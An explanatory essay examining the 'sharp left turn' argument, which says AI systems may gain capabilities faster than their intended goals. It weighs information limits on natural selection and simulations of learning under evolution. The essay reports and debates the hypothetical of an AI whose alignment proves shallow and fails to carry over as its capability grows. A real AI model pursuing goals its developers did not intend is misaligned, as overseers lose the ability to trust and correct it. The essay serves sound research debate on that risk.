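# Feedback that natural selection never observed as a source of human capability, and its possible counterpart in AI training

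## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Humans acquire most of their skills within a lifetime, from what they see and feel and from what other people tell them, whereas natural selection changes a species through differences in who leaves descendants. For example, a toolmaker shaping a hand axe strikes the stone at too steep an angle, sees it break in the wrong place, and tilts the next blow. She makes the correction in a few seconds, using details such as where the crack ran, how the blow sounded, and how it felt in her wrist. None of this detail enters her genes. If her tools improve over the years, her family may eat slightly better, and perhaps one more of her children will live to have children. Selection can act on the results of her thousands of strikes only through that small difference in the number of her descendants.

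One argument in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, starts from this difference. According to this argument, human capability outpaced natural selection because learners could use feedback that selection could not. The concern is that AI systems could similarly outpace their training, gaining abilities that nobody trained into them faster than they acquire the goals their developers intended.

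### Selection, learning and training

*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) quotes the most common summary of natural selection, which comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals in a population differ in body and behaviour. Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Any process that meets these conditions will change a population, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* adds that the process has to repeat over many cycles before it can explain an adaptation such as the eye. No step in the cycle copies an animal's memories into its genes.

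Lifetime learning means the changes that experience makes in an individual's brain. Natural selection produced the mechanisms for it, including innate reward signals, such as pain, sweetness and social approval, that make an animal repeat some actions and avoid others. Eating is rewarding only because an evolved mechanism makes it so. People also use imitation, teaching, language and records to pass on what they have learned, which is called cultural transmission.

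A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights by gradient descent. They choose a loss, *L*, which measures how badly the network did on some examples. Calculus then gives, for each weight *w*, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed, and the procedure moves every weight a small step (of size η) in the direction that lowers the loss:

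new *w* = old *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

In pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and the loss measures how little probability it gave to the token that came next. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task, a checker or a second model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Often the whole attempt gets a single score, called an outcome reward, such as 1 if code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

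In most systems the weights then stay fixed while people use the model. A model can still improve within a session by using what it has read there, such as an error message or a user's correction. Researchers call this in-context learning. Some systems also keep these gains by storing notes or updating the weights later. This is deployment-time learning. Natural selection and AI training each shape a learner from outside, so the term "outer process" covers both.

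### What it means to observe feedback

We need to define "observe" to say what selection did or did not observe, because an outer process cannot literally see. It helps to ask what would happen if the feedback had been different.

Feedback is *observed directly* when its content is used to calculate the outer process's next change. For example, if a sentence in the pretraining text describes how flint fractures, the loss is computed on those words, and different words would have changed the weights differently.

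Feedback is *observed through outcomes* when it affects the outer process only by changing a summary result, such as the number of offspring or a pass/fail score. The toolmaker's broken stone is an example. If two toolmakers find the right angle through different mistakes, but end up with equally good tools and equally many children, the difference between their mistakes has no effect on later selection.

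Feedback is *unobserved* when it does not affect the outer process in either way. For example, a childless old man with no living relatives loses a board game and plays better the next day. Similarly, a user corrects a chatbot and it does better for the rest of the session, but nothing from the session reaches the developer.

Strictly, then, natural selection "never observed" only the content of the feedback people learn from. Much of that feedback still affected selection through its outcomes. Ancestors who got more out of it left more descendants, which is why people have eyes that can follow a crack in a stone and brains that adjust the next blow. Over many generations, selection may even favour people who are born with part of a skill that their ancestors had to learn. But the number of children who survive does not show which of ten thousand strikes went wrong, or why.

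An outcome reward in AI training looks much like a count of offspring, which is a large part of the argument's appeal, but the match is imperfect. An error message that a model reads halfway through a task can enter the calculation of the update as context for what the model did next, even when the final score alone decides whether the update encourages or discourages the attempt.

### The argument in four premises

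With these distinctions in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human learners used feedback whose content natural selection could not use.
2. This feedback drove the gain in human capability.
3. AI training or deployment has a comparable gap between the feedback a system learns from and the feedback whose content the outer process uses.
4. Capability gained through such a gap need not bring the intended values with it.

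The argument grew out of a remark in Nate Soares's 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed that some AI system would come to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He pointed out that humanity reached the Moon without "many generations of killing off the least-successful rocket engineers" to refine the brain for rocketry. He expected the system's alignment (the match between what it pursues and what its developers intended) to prove shallow at the same point, which he called the sharp left turn. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page defines it as a scenario in which an AI in training becomes capable across many new domains, but its earlier alignment does not carry over to them.

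The remark about rocket engineers is a weaker claim than the four premises. It is only that selection never tested people on rocketry, and it doesn't identify the feedback that took the place of such tests. Soares himself explained the reach of human capability by saying that good reasoning forms "something like an attractor well". A learner can get the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different problems, so one that starts to pick them up tends to keep going. In his view, the goal that the reasoning serves can vary freely, and nothing comparable pulls it towards what the developers want. He mentioned the reply that the invention of culture might explain the human lead, but chose not to argue about it there.

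An early reply to Soares's post argued that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development, so the human example does not help distinguish promising proposals from hopeless ones. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, went further and attributed the surge in human capability to causes peculiar to evolution. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, which disputes that essay, notes that it won first prize in an AI contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky made the comparison with evolution central to a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and more replies followed.

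### What would support each premise

Whether selection could use the content of lifetime feedback (premise 1) depends largely on the amounts of information involved. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Yudkowsky gave the writer Scott Alexander a rough calculation. Each brain that evolution tried yielded "a differential replication score", and millions of generations produced about 7.5 megabytes of evolved information. A brain wired by that information then learns from terabytes of experience. The 7.5-megabyte figure rests on two round guesses, that nine tenths of the genome is junk and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain. Population genetics provides a firmer basis. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, by charlesr-w, collects classical results that together limit how much information a population can gain from its environment in one generation. Simulation can also help, because a programmer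 can evolve artificial learners under selection alone and then examine what their genes contain.

No such calculation can show that the feedback *drove* the human gain (premise 2). A rat in a maze also learns from sights and smells whose content selection cannot use, but rats have made no comparable gain, so the gap cannot be the whole explanation. Something must have made it far more useful to people, and there are several accounts of what. Pope credits culture, which preserves part of what each generation learns after its members die. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, thinks that the transmission of ideas is only part of the explanation. He argues that progress requires people to generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and keep building on those without limit. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming that humans developed this combination and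 chimpanzees did not.

One of Byrnes's examples is a problem for premise 2. He says that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although no new data reached them. They rely on a sense of whether ideas are plausible and coherent, and that sense improves with use. A defender of the premise could reply that the mathematicians' judgments of their own work are a kind of feedback, or that they owe their judgment to years of earlier teaching and correction. Both replies have some force. But the first broadens "feedback" to cover nearly all thinking, and the premise then explains rather little about why sights, tools and teachers mattered. The best evidence for choosing among these accounts comes from comparing people with other animals, and people who can draw on others' knowledge with people who cannot.

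Anyone who looks for a comparable gap in AI (premise 3) has to decide which part of AI development plays the role of selection, and writers on the subject disagree about this. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* gives that role to gradient descent. He notes that deep learning has separate phases of training and use, whereas human learning seems to have no such division. On this view, the gap would lie between training and whatever a model picks up afterwards. Byrnes had already objected to the usual comparison in 2021, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. For a program that learns to play Pac-Man, he matches the code to the genome and the training run to a lifetime of learning, while evolution corresponds at most to an automated search over a handful of settings. Gradient descent is then the learner's own way of using feedback, and the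 programmers play the role of selection, though they can observe much more of what is going on.

Even under the comparison that most favors the argument, the gap may be small. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that developers choose both the text and the rewards, and that gradient descent adjusts each weight on each training example, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. Pope argues that to reproduce the human case, a developer would have to build a learner inside the system, give it billions of times more optimization power than the training process around it, and let it run without supervision. He thinks no sensible developer would do this, if only because it would waste computing power.

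*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* treats the disagreement as one about degree. It proposes the term "slack" for the "temporal, informational, and causal gap between learning and feedback", and suggests that one might measure it by how much unsupervised reasoning a model does between rewarded actions. No one has yet turned that suggestion into an agreed metric. For now, the evidence on premise 3 has to come from the training algorithms, experiments on models that learn after training, and what companies do with the feedback their deployed systems receive.

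Premise 4 is only that capability gained through the gap *need not* bring the intended values with it. A sharp left turn requires Soares's stronger prediction that by default it will not. His evidence is again human evolution. Selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which served reproduction well enough, but when people came to understand reproduction, they kept the desires and invented condoms. Yudkowsky supports the prediction with the idea that reality corrects false beliefs but not unwanted values. Experiments that give a trained model new abilities and then test whether its goals have survived provide more direct evidence than human evolution does.

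Soares's reasons for pessimism do not include a gap in feedback, so refuting premises 1 to 3 would not refute those reasons. Premises 1 to 3 could also be true while premise 4 is false, if the intended values reliably carried over as the model gained new capability. For example, a model might want patients to recover and, while in use, learn a great deal of medicine from feedback its developers never see. Its wish for their recovery could still guide how it uses that knowledge. People often have preferences about things they do not know how to do. Byrnes, explaining the optimists' case, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is against making one.

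## How much of a lifetime's feedback can reach natural selection

Premise 1, that selection could not use the content of lifetime feedback, can be tested with arithmetic. Geneticists have estimated how many bits of information one generation of selection can add to a species' genes, and neuroscientists have estimated how many bits a person handles while awake.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each answer halves the possibilities, so three answers identify one of eight and twenty identify one of about a million. Identifying one of *n* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *n* bits.

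### Limits on what selection can add

Deaths can also narrow down possibilities. Yudkowsky's post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* imagines that two parents have 16 children on average. For the population to stay the same size, all but two must die or fail to reproduce. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, or 3 bits. Real selection achieves less because many deaths are bad luck, as when a child with excellent genes drowns in a flood.

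The geneticist Motoo Kimura turned this idea into a rate in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), which defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. Suppose that 1 individual in 1,024 carries a useful variant of a gene. If everyone eventually carries it, the population has gained log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the population doubles each generation and half of it then dies, with every death falling on a non-carrier, the variant's share doubles each generation. It then takes 10 generations to spread, at 1 bit per generation. Weaker selection takes longer, but J. B. S. Haldane had proved that it needs the same total number of deaths, and Kimura noticed that this total equals the information gained (*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, 2011). At the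 rates of evolution that geneticists then considered typical, the gain came to about 0.29 bits per generation.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he derived in 1995. He counts only information that shows in the body or in behaviour. For example, if half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. When each pair has *N* offspring, his long-run limit is log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, which gives 3 bits for the family of 16. That total has to cover the immune system, the limbs and everything else that selection improves, so he expects less than 1 bit for the brain. His more realistic example is a new organ or behaviour that needs 40 bits of design and raises the number of offspring by 20 percent. If it evolves in ten steps of 2 percent each, it takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits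 per generation.

The physicist David MacKay got a very different answer in 1999 and repeated it in a 2003 textbook. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. If only mutation produces new variants, the population gains about 1 bit per generation. If parents also mix their genomes, it gains something like √*G* bits, which is 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits. The number of good positions in a random genome varies like the number of heads in *G* coin tosses. It is about *G*/2, give or take an amount proportional to √*G*, and removing the less fit half raises the average by a similar amount. Without sex, offspring are near copies of their parents, so the differences among them soon run out, while sex keeps producing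 new combinations for selection to act on.

Worden finds the model absurd because it assumes that the effects of good positions add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one of its enzymes fails, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. This objection is strong where the parts of a new mechanism have to work together, but weaker for traits like height, which depend on thousands of small genetic differences whose effects roughly add. Worden also concedes that his derivation was not rigorous.

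A more general result explains much of the disagreement. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare the populations one would expect with selection to those one would expect from mutation and chance alone. The further apart the two sets of probabilities are, the more information selection has added. They prove that

gain per generation ≤ *k* · *N* · *C*

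Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction where selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how unequally the different genotypes reproduce:

*C* = Σ *x* · *w* · log₂ *w*

In this sum, *x* is a genotype's share of the population and *w* is its number of offspring relative to the average. If everyone reproduces equally, *C* is 0. If half the population leaves no offspring for genetic reasons and the other half leaves twice the average, *C* is 1.

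This limit is looser than the early ones by a factor of *N*. Kimura and Worden assumed selection strong enough to carry a variant through the population regardless of luck. Much of that selection only makes the variant spread faster than necessary. Weak selection on many genes at once is more efficient because it only shifts the odds for each. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, selection shifted the odds at each of 1,000 positions by less than a tenth of a bit, for a total of 88 bits.

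With a long-run population of 10,000 and a modest *C* of 0.03, the formula gives a limit of 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome over a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, partly because selection often reverses its earlier gains when conditions change. A *C* of 1 would raise the limit to 20,000 bits. The limit also grows with the population, so it is hardly a constraint for the billions of people alive today.

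If nobody has more than 15 children, recording how many children someone had takes only 4 bits, so each person contributes little information to natural selection.

### What a person takes in

For the human side of the comparison, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A very fast typist produces 10 characters per second, and each carries only about 1 bit because English is so predictable. The paper reports similar rates for tasks that do not depend on finger speed. For example, a champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he takes in about 65 bits, or nearly 12 per second.

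At 10 bits per second, 20 years of 16-hour days come to about 4.2 billion bits. The table compares this with the limits on selection.

| Estimate for selection | Bits per generation | 4.2 billion bits is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura, at typical rates | 0.29 | 14 billion |
| Worden, for the brain | under 1 | over 4 billion |
| Hledík and colleagues, with *C* = 0.03 | 600 | 7 million |
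| MacKay, with sexual reproduction | 10,000 | 420,000 |
| Hledík and colleagues, with *C* = 1 | 20,000 | 210,000 |

The 4.2 billion bits measure behavioural throughput, which is neither what the senses receive nor what a person learns, so these factors are less decisive than they look. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits count only information that changes the outcome of a task, such as which key someone hits, but not whether they hit it slightly harder. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate also leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". The toolmaker's sense of the blow in her wrist is partly feedback of this kind.

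Sensory input is far larger, but its size depends on where it is measured. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second and that the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million. *The restless brain* puts the flow at a million bits per second out of the retina and 10,000 into the visual cortex. Over 20 years of waking life, these rates add up to between about half a terabyte and more than 50 petabytes. Yudkowsky's "terabytes of experience" fall within this range. Behavioural throughput over the same period comes to about half a gigabyte.

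The amount of useful knowledge is probably much smaller than either. A typist who copies manuscripts for 20 years may remember almost none of them. Even a lasting change that experience makes in the brain can contain very little information. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Zheng and Meister estimate that the kittens learned about 2 bits, because the stripes narrowed the range of angles they saw from 180 degrees to about 40.

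No one has measured what fraction of a person's throughput becomes useful knowledge. If one bit in a thousand does, a person gains 4.2 million bits in 20 years, still 210 times the most generous figure in the table. If only one in a million does, the person gains 4,200 bits, which is below the two largest figures but above the others. The gap is therefore very likely real, but its size is uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

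### The genome and the wiring of the brain

Another common argument is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each of which can be one of four letters, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. Zheng and Meister estimate that specifying the strength of every synapse, or connection between neurons, would take 500 trillion bits, about 80,000 times as many. *Lost in translation* infers from a similar comparison that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone.

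Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that the genome contains compact rules for wiring a brain, much as a short knitting pattern can describe a large blanket. He argues that these rules, rather than experience, account for most animal behaviour. For example, spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own.

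Experience could not fill the gap either at 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in information at a memory champion's pace, day and night for 100 years, would acquire about 30 billion bits. That is less than one ten-thousandth of what the synapses could hold, so most of that capacity must be unused, redundant or set by repeated rules. The comparison with the brain's wiring shows that genes cannot specify a brain connection by connection, but it is poor evidence for premise 1 because it is little guide to how much people learn.

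### Pope's count of brain updates

Pope made the comparison by counting learning steps. He assumed that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one per generation. He then supposed that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters its lasting culture, and concluded that culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

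The multiplication is right if the brain keeps updating during sleep. Its weak point is treating one brain update and one generation of selection as equal steps. Pope thinks a brain update is probably the more effective of the two. But most brain updates concern one person's surroundings, such as where she left her keys, whereas a generation of selection sums up thousands of whole lives.

The same calculation in bits gives 420,000 bits per generation, one ten-thousandth of 4.2 billion. This is 420,000 times a limit on selection of 1 bit, a larger ratio than Pope claimed, but only 700 times a limit of 600 bits and 21 times a limit of 20,000. Culture transmits more than selection under all three limits, but how much more depends mostly on which theory of selection one accepts.

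The calculation also depends on the figure of one part in 10,000, which Pope offered as a cautious guess. A chimpanzee that lived for 20 years and made two updates per second would reach the same 1.2 billion. The calculation sets people apart by the fraction that survives them, and Pope had no measurement of that fraction. It has surely changed over time as well, since writing preserves things that a village without it would lose.

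### A narrow channel and a short time

Even if selection adds little information in each generation, the total can be large after many generations. Worden estimates that at a tenth of a bit per generation, 100 million generations could have put 10 million bits of design into animal brains.

People have had far less time to adapt to their recent inventions. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago and modern science roughly 400 years ago. If a generation lasts 20 to 30 years, there have been 400 to 600 generations since the first farmers and 13 to 20 since the scientific revolution. The first liquid-fuelled rocket flew in 1926, only 43 years before the Moon landing, so some people were adults throughout that period.

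Suppose that in 1600 one person in 10,000 carried a gene variant that helped with physics, and that carriers had 10 percent more children than everyone else, which is a very large advantage. After 16 generations, about one person in 2,200 would carry it. If selection could carry more bits per generation, more variants could spread at once, but each would still be rare. Breeders can change animals a good deal in 16 generations by choosing every parent for one trait and drawing on many common variants together, but people were never selected this way for skill at physics. Selection therefore can't have contributed much to the growth of science.

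The period since farming began is less clear-cut. With a steady advantage of 2 percent, a variant could go from one person in 10,000 to about half the population in 480 generations. Selection did respond to farming in some ways, such as by spreading the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Before that, the human brain grew rapidly over about 2 million years, or roughly 70,000 to 100,000 generations. That was long enough for selection to produce better learners, and perhaps to make some learned skills partly inborn (the Baldwin effect).

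Soares's remark about rocket engineers therefore depends only on the short time selection has had, and it would hold even if selection could have used the content of every engineer's mistakes. The difference between limited time and limited information matters for the comparison with AI, because a pass/fail score also carries little information, but developers can repeat a training task many thousands of times.

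These calculations leave premise 2 open, because the gap in bits is large in other animals too. Zheng and Meister found that a tethered fly steers at a rate of 0.62 bits per second when its surroundings rotate. At that rate, a fly that steered for 12 hours a day would process about 800,000 bits in a month, far more than its genes could gain in a generation under Kimura's and Worden's limits. A genetic change can also have a large effect without requiring many bits. Worden thinks that the human brain grew mainly by adding more of the circuits other primates already had, which takes little new genetic information. A few changes of that kind could have made the same sights, sounds and advice far more useful.

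## Simulations of learners that evolve under selection alone

In a computer simulation, the programmer decides exactly what selection can use. Individuals learn during their lives from the signals the program supplies. When they reproduce, the program copies the genes they were born with and discards what they learned. Whose genes it copies depends only on survival or the number of offspring, so any inherited improvement has to come through those outcomes.

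### One useful brain in a million

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms whose brains have 20 possible connections. Only one pattern of connections is useful, and a brain with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms: 1 puts the connection in, 0 leaves it out, and ? installs a switch that the organism can set for itself. The organism learns by trying random settings of its switches until it finds the useful pattern or runs out of guesses.

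The original simulation had 1,000 organisms with up to 1,000 guesses each, according to Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, who ran it again. At the start, half of all genes were switches, a quarter were correct and a quarter were wrong. An organism's chance of mating was proportional to its fitness. If it found the pattern on guess *g*, this was

fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − *g*/1,000)

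An organism born with the whole pattern had a fitness of 20, and one that never found it had a fitness of 1.

There are 2²⁰ possible patterns, or about a million. Without learning, a near miss is no fitter than any other wrong pattern, so selection can't favor it, and Hinton and Nowlan report that evolution alone never solved the problem. They add that an organism born with the right pattern would probably not pass it on, because mating would mix its genes with a partner's wrong ones.

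Learning lets selection favour organisms that have only some of the correct genes. About 3 of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes (0.75²⁰ is roughly 0.003). If one of them has ten switches, each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and the chance of succeeding within 1,000 guesses is about 62 percent. If it succeeds on guess 500, its fitness is 10.5, so it can expect about ten times as many matings as an organism that fails. Its offspring inherit its correct genes and its switches, but not the settings it found. An organism with only five switches needs 32 guesses on average, for a fitness of about 19.4, so fitness rises as correct genes replace switches.

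In the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896, learning keeps individuals alive when they are born with only part of what they need, and their descendants may eventually be born with the rest. Turney explains in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* why this does not require learning to alter the genes. If some animals stretch their necks to reach high leaves, they pass on the ability to stretch, not the stretched neck. But that ability keeps the population fed long enough for longer necks to evolve by ordinary selection.

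In the simulation, one generation can make up to a million guesses, but selection acts on only 1,000 fitness values, so the guesses influence selection only through their effect on fitness. Hinton and Nowlan argue that in a search this difficult, each guess can still help evolution almost as much as producing and testing a whole new organism.

Fontanari and Santos object that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. The wrong genes disappeared, but many switches remained, and a learned pattern becomes innate only when the switches disappear too. They ran the simulation many thousands of times, continuing the successful runs until every organism had the same genes. The whole pattern became innate in 16.7 percent of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. They estimate the chance without learning at about 9 in 100 million, extrapolating from populations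 that began with more correct genes. By this estimate, learning made the outcome nearly two million times more likely. But when switches were rare at the start, learning made the pattern less likely to become innate.

Switches survive because learning can hide genetic differences from selection. An organism with three switches needs eight guesses on average, so its fitness is about 19.85, less than 1 percent below that of an organism born with the full pattern, and selection between them is weak. Biologists and computer scientists call this the hiding effect, and the main work on it is by Giles Mayley. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) reports that Mayley varied the fitness penalty for learning and how closely small genetic changes corresponded to small changes in behaviour. Learned traits became innate more readily when the penalty was high and the correspondence was close.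 In some conditions, the penalty outweighed the benefit of learning. Fontanari and Santos found something similar when they varied the number of guesses allowed. The pattern was most likely to become innate at around 256 guesses, about a quarter of the number in the original simulation.

Hinton and Nowlan's model leaves out how organisms come to recognize success, which matters more for premise 1. An organism needs this ability to stop guessing when it finds the useful pattern. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote that the ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) points out that the experimenters supplied it in the model. A real animal has no experimenter to tell it when its brain is wired correctly, so it needs some internal way of judging how things are going, and selection has to produce that as well.

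### Inherited standards of success

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman asked whether individuals could learn if natural selection were the only outside feedback on how well they were doing. Their agents live in a grid world with plants to eat, trees to hide in and carnivores to avoid. Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move, and the evaluation network uses the same information to give the agent's situation a single numerical score. Learning makes a move more likely in similar circumstances if the score rises afterwards, and less likely if it falls.

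An agent inherits the starting weights of both networks. Learning changes the action network, but the evaluation network stays the same for life. An agent whose evaluation network gives nearby plants a high score will learn to approach them, eat well and probably have offspring, while one whose network gives nearby carnivores a high score will learn to approach carnivores. Over the generations, the surviving evaluation networks should be those that lead agents to learn useful behaviour, even though selection never uses the sensations the networks score.

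In his work on evolution and knowledge, the psychologist Donald Campbell had called such internal evaluation mechanisms "vicarious selectors", which stand in for selection by death. They let an animal abandon a harmful action because it hurts or tastes bad, and try something else. Nolfi and Floreano similarly suggest that evolution can turn sensory information into rewards or teaching signals that the individual generates for itself.

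Ackley and Littman reported that agents with both learning and evolution outlived the others, but they published no code, learning rates or statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each version. A trial ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps. They also tested agents that used short lists of if-then rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average trial length in steps.

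| What the agents had | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither (fixed random weights) | 905 | not tested |

Learning alone beat evolution alone with both kinds of agent, and the combination did best. But these results are weak evidence that evolved evaluation networks helped. With neural networks, the combination lasted only 6 percent longer than learning alone, and evolution alone did worse than agents that moved at random (864 steps). One likely reason is that 2,000 steps gave selection very little time. Ackley and Littman followed some populations for more than 3 million steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also do not explain why learning alone worked so well, even though those agents inherited nothing and so learned from evaluations that selection had not shaped.

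In Ackley and Littman's longest runs, agents at first had to learn to approach plants, but their descendants were later born with the tendency, as Baldwin would have expected. Once agents behaved well from birth, a bad evaluation network did them little harm, so selection no longer removed it. Ackley and Littman called this shielding, a form of hiding in which good innate behaviour conceals a bad evaluation network from selection.

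### Rewards for agents that cannot sense fitness

Ackley and Littman's agents could sense their own health and energy, the two quantities that largely determined whether they would die or reproduce. Batali and Grundy considered this too easy, because the evaluation network needed to do little more than read those quantities. They built abstract worlds in which agents receive no information about fitness. Each world has 16 numbered states and four actions, and every state adds 1 to an agent's fitness, subtracts 1 or leaves it unchanged. The agent receives only the state's number, written in binary. An inherited reward network scores each new state, and that score trains the agent's action network.

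In one of the worlds, states 0, 4, 8 and 12 are good, states 1, 5, 9 and 13 are bad, and the rest are neutral. The last two binary digits of a state's number are therefore enough to tell a good state from a bad one. Choosing an action is harder, because the effects of the actions follow a different cycle from the fitness values.

Agents in the first generation gained nothing from learning because their reward networks gave roughly random scores. By generation 20, learning improved the agents' behaviour. By generation 200, the correlation between the reward networks' scores and the true fitness values was just over 0.7. Agents that had 500 rounds of learning averaged 0.63 points per move, compared with 0.44 for agents that could not learn. The learning agents' behaviour before any learning had also improved.

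Batali and Grundy explain the gain as a division of labour in which selection supplied information about which states were good, and each agent learned how to reach them. This can save information. By a rough count, listing the best action in each of 16 states takes 32 bits, at 2 bits for each choice among four actions. Labelling each of the four possible endings of a state's number as good, bad or neutral takes only about 6 bits. The networks in the simulation do not store their knowledge so compactly, but the count suggests how a small amount of information from selection could support much more learned behaviour when it is simpler to specify what is good than how to get it.

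Learning did not reliably raise fitness in the two other worlds, where the fitness values and the effects of actions were harder to predict, and in some versions it lowered fitness. The mistakes agents make while learning also lower their fitness in these simulations, because fitness is averaged over all their moves. So whether an evolved reward raises fitness depends on the structure of the world and on how the agent learns.

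The reward networks that evolved in the favourable world tracked fitness inaccurately, and some of their errors helped by making important features of the world easier to learn. The computer scientists Satinder Singh and Andrew Barto and the psychologist Richard Lewis studied this more generally in 2009. They gave a learner a lifetime with each of many possible reward functions and ranked the functions by the fitness that the learner achieved. In one of their grid worlds, fitness depended only on how much time the agent spent not hungry, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. The best reward function took thirst into account as well as hunger. A learner with limited time can do better with rewards for intermediate steps than with fitness itself as its reward.

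Turney also argues that no animal could aim directly at maximizing its fitness, because it cannot calculate how each action will affect its number of descendants. It has to pursue simpler goals, such as finding sweet and fatty food, and how well these serve its fitness depends on the environment.

### A reward that led to extinction

In most of these models, the program arranges the matings. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008), the agents decide whether to mate, so learning could change that decision too. The simulation began with 500 agents, 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. Poison took away twice as much energy as food supplied, and agents that ran out of energy died. Each parent gave a third of its energy to its child.

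Griffioen and colleagues first rewarded agents for gaining energy and penalized them for losing it. This is a sensible signal for learning what to eat, but mating usually used more energy than any other action, so the agents learned to avoid it. After about 15,000 steps the population had almost died out. On average, agents mated once every 3,000 steps, while their average age was only 1,000 steps.

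The population survived when the experimenters gave mating its own fixed reward. Even a reward of zero was enough, since every other action except eating used energy. A larger reward led to more mating.

The paper also reports that a population with evolution but no learning died out after about 1,000 steps. This is weak evidence about the power of selection, because agents could not mate until they were 1,000 steps old and none started out older than 365, so selection had barely one generation to act. A second world with milder poison, where evolution alone could sustain the population, allows a fairer comparison. There, agents without learning became better than agents with learning at choosing edible plants, and stored more energy. Learning had kept poor eaters alive, apparently because they saved energy by doing nothing, so selection removed them more slowly. Griffioen and colleagues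 identify this as Mayley's hiding effect.

The extinction depended on a reward that selection could not change, because the experimenters chose it and gave every agent the same one. Without variation in reward, a learner can become very good at pursuing its reward and still leave no descendants. If the agents had inherited different rewards, those that found mating less unpleasant would have left more offspring, and their rewards might have spread. Griffioen and colleagues propose adding inherited differences in reward as a follow-up.

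### Learning from more than reward

A reward indicates only how good an action was, whereas other feedback can indicate what the learner should have done. In Turney's example, a learner sorting items into ten classes puts one in class 3 when it belongs in class 8. If the learner is given the right answer, it can use class 8 next time, but if it is told only that class 3 was wrong, nine possibilities remain. If all ten classes are equally likely, the right answer provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, and being told that class 3 is wrong provides about 0.15 bits. Turney concludes that evolution combined with learning from correct answers can beat evolution alone when the environment provides detailed feedback.

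An animal that predicts what it will sense next soon gets the correct answer from its own senses. Nolfi and Floreano describe a 1994 experiment in which 100 simulated animals searched a grid for food. The 20 that ate most each left five offspring. During their lives, the animals learned to predict how each move would change the distance and direction of the nearest food. Selection used only the amount of food they ate, not their predictions. Populations that learned to predict became better at finding food than populations that did not, and they improved in fewer generations.

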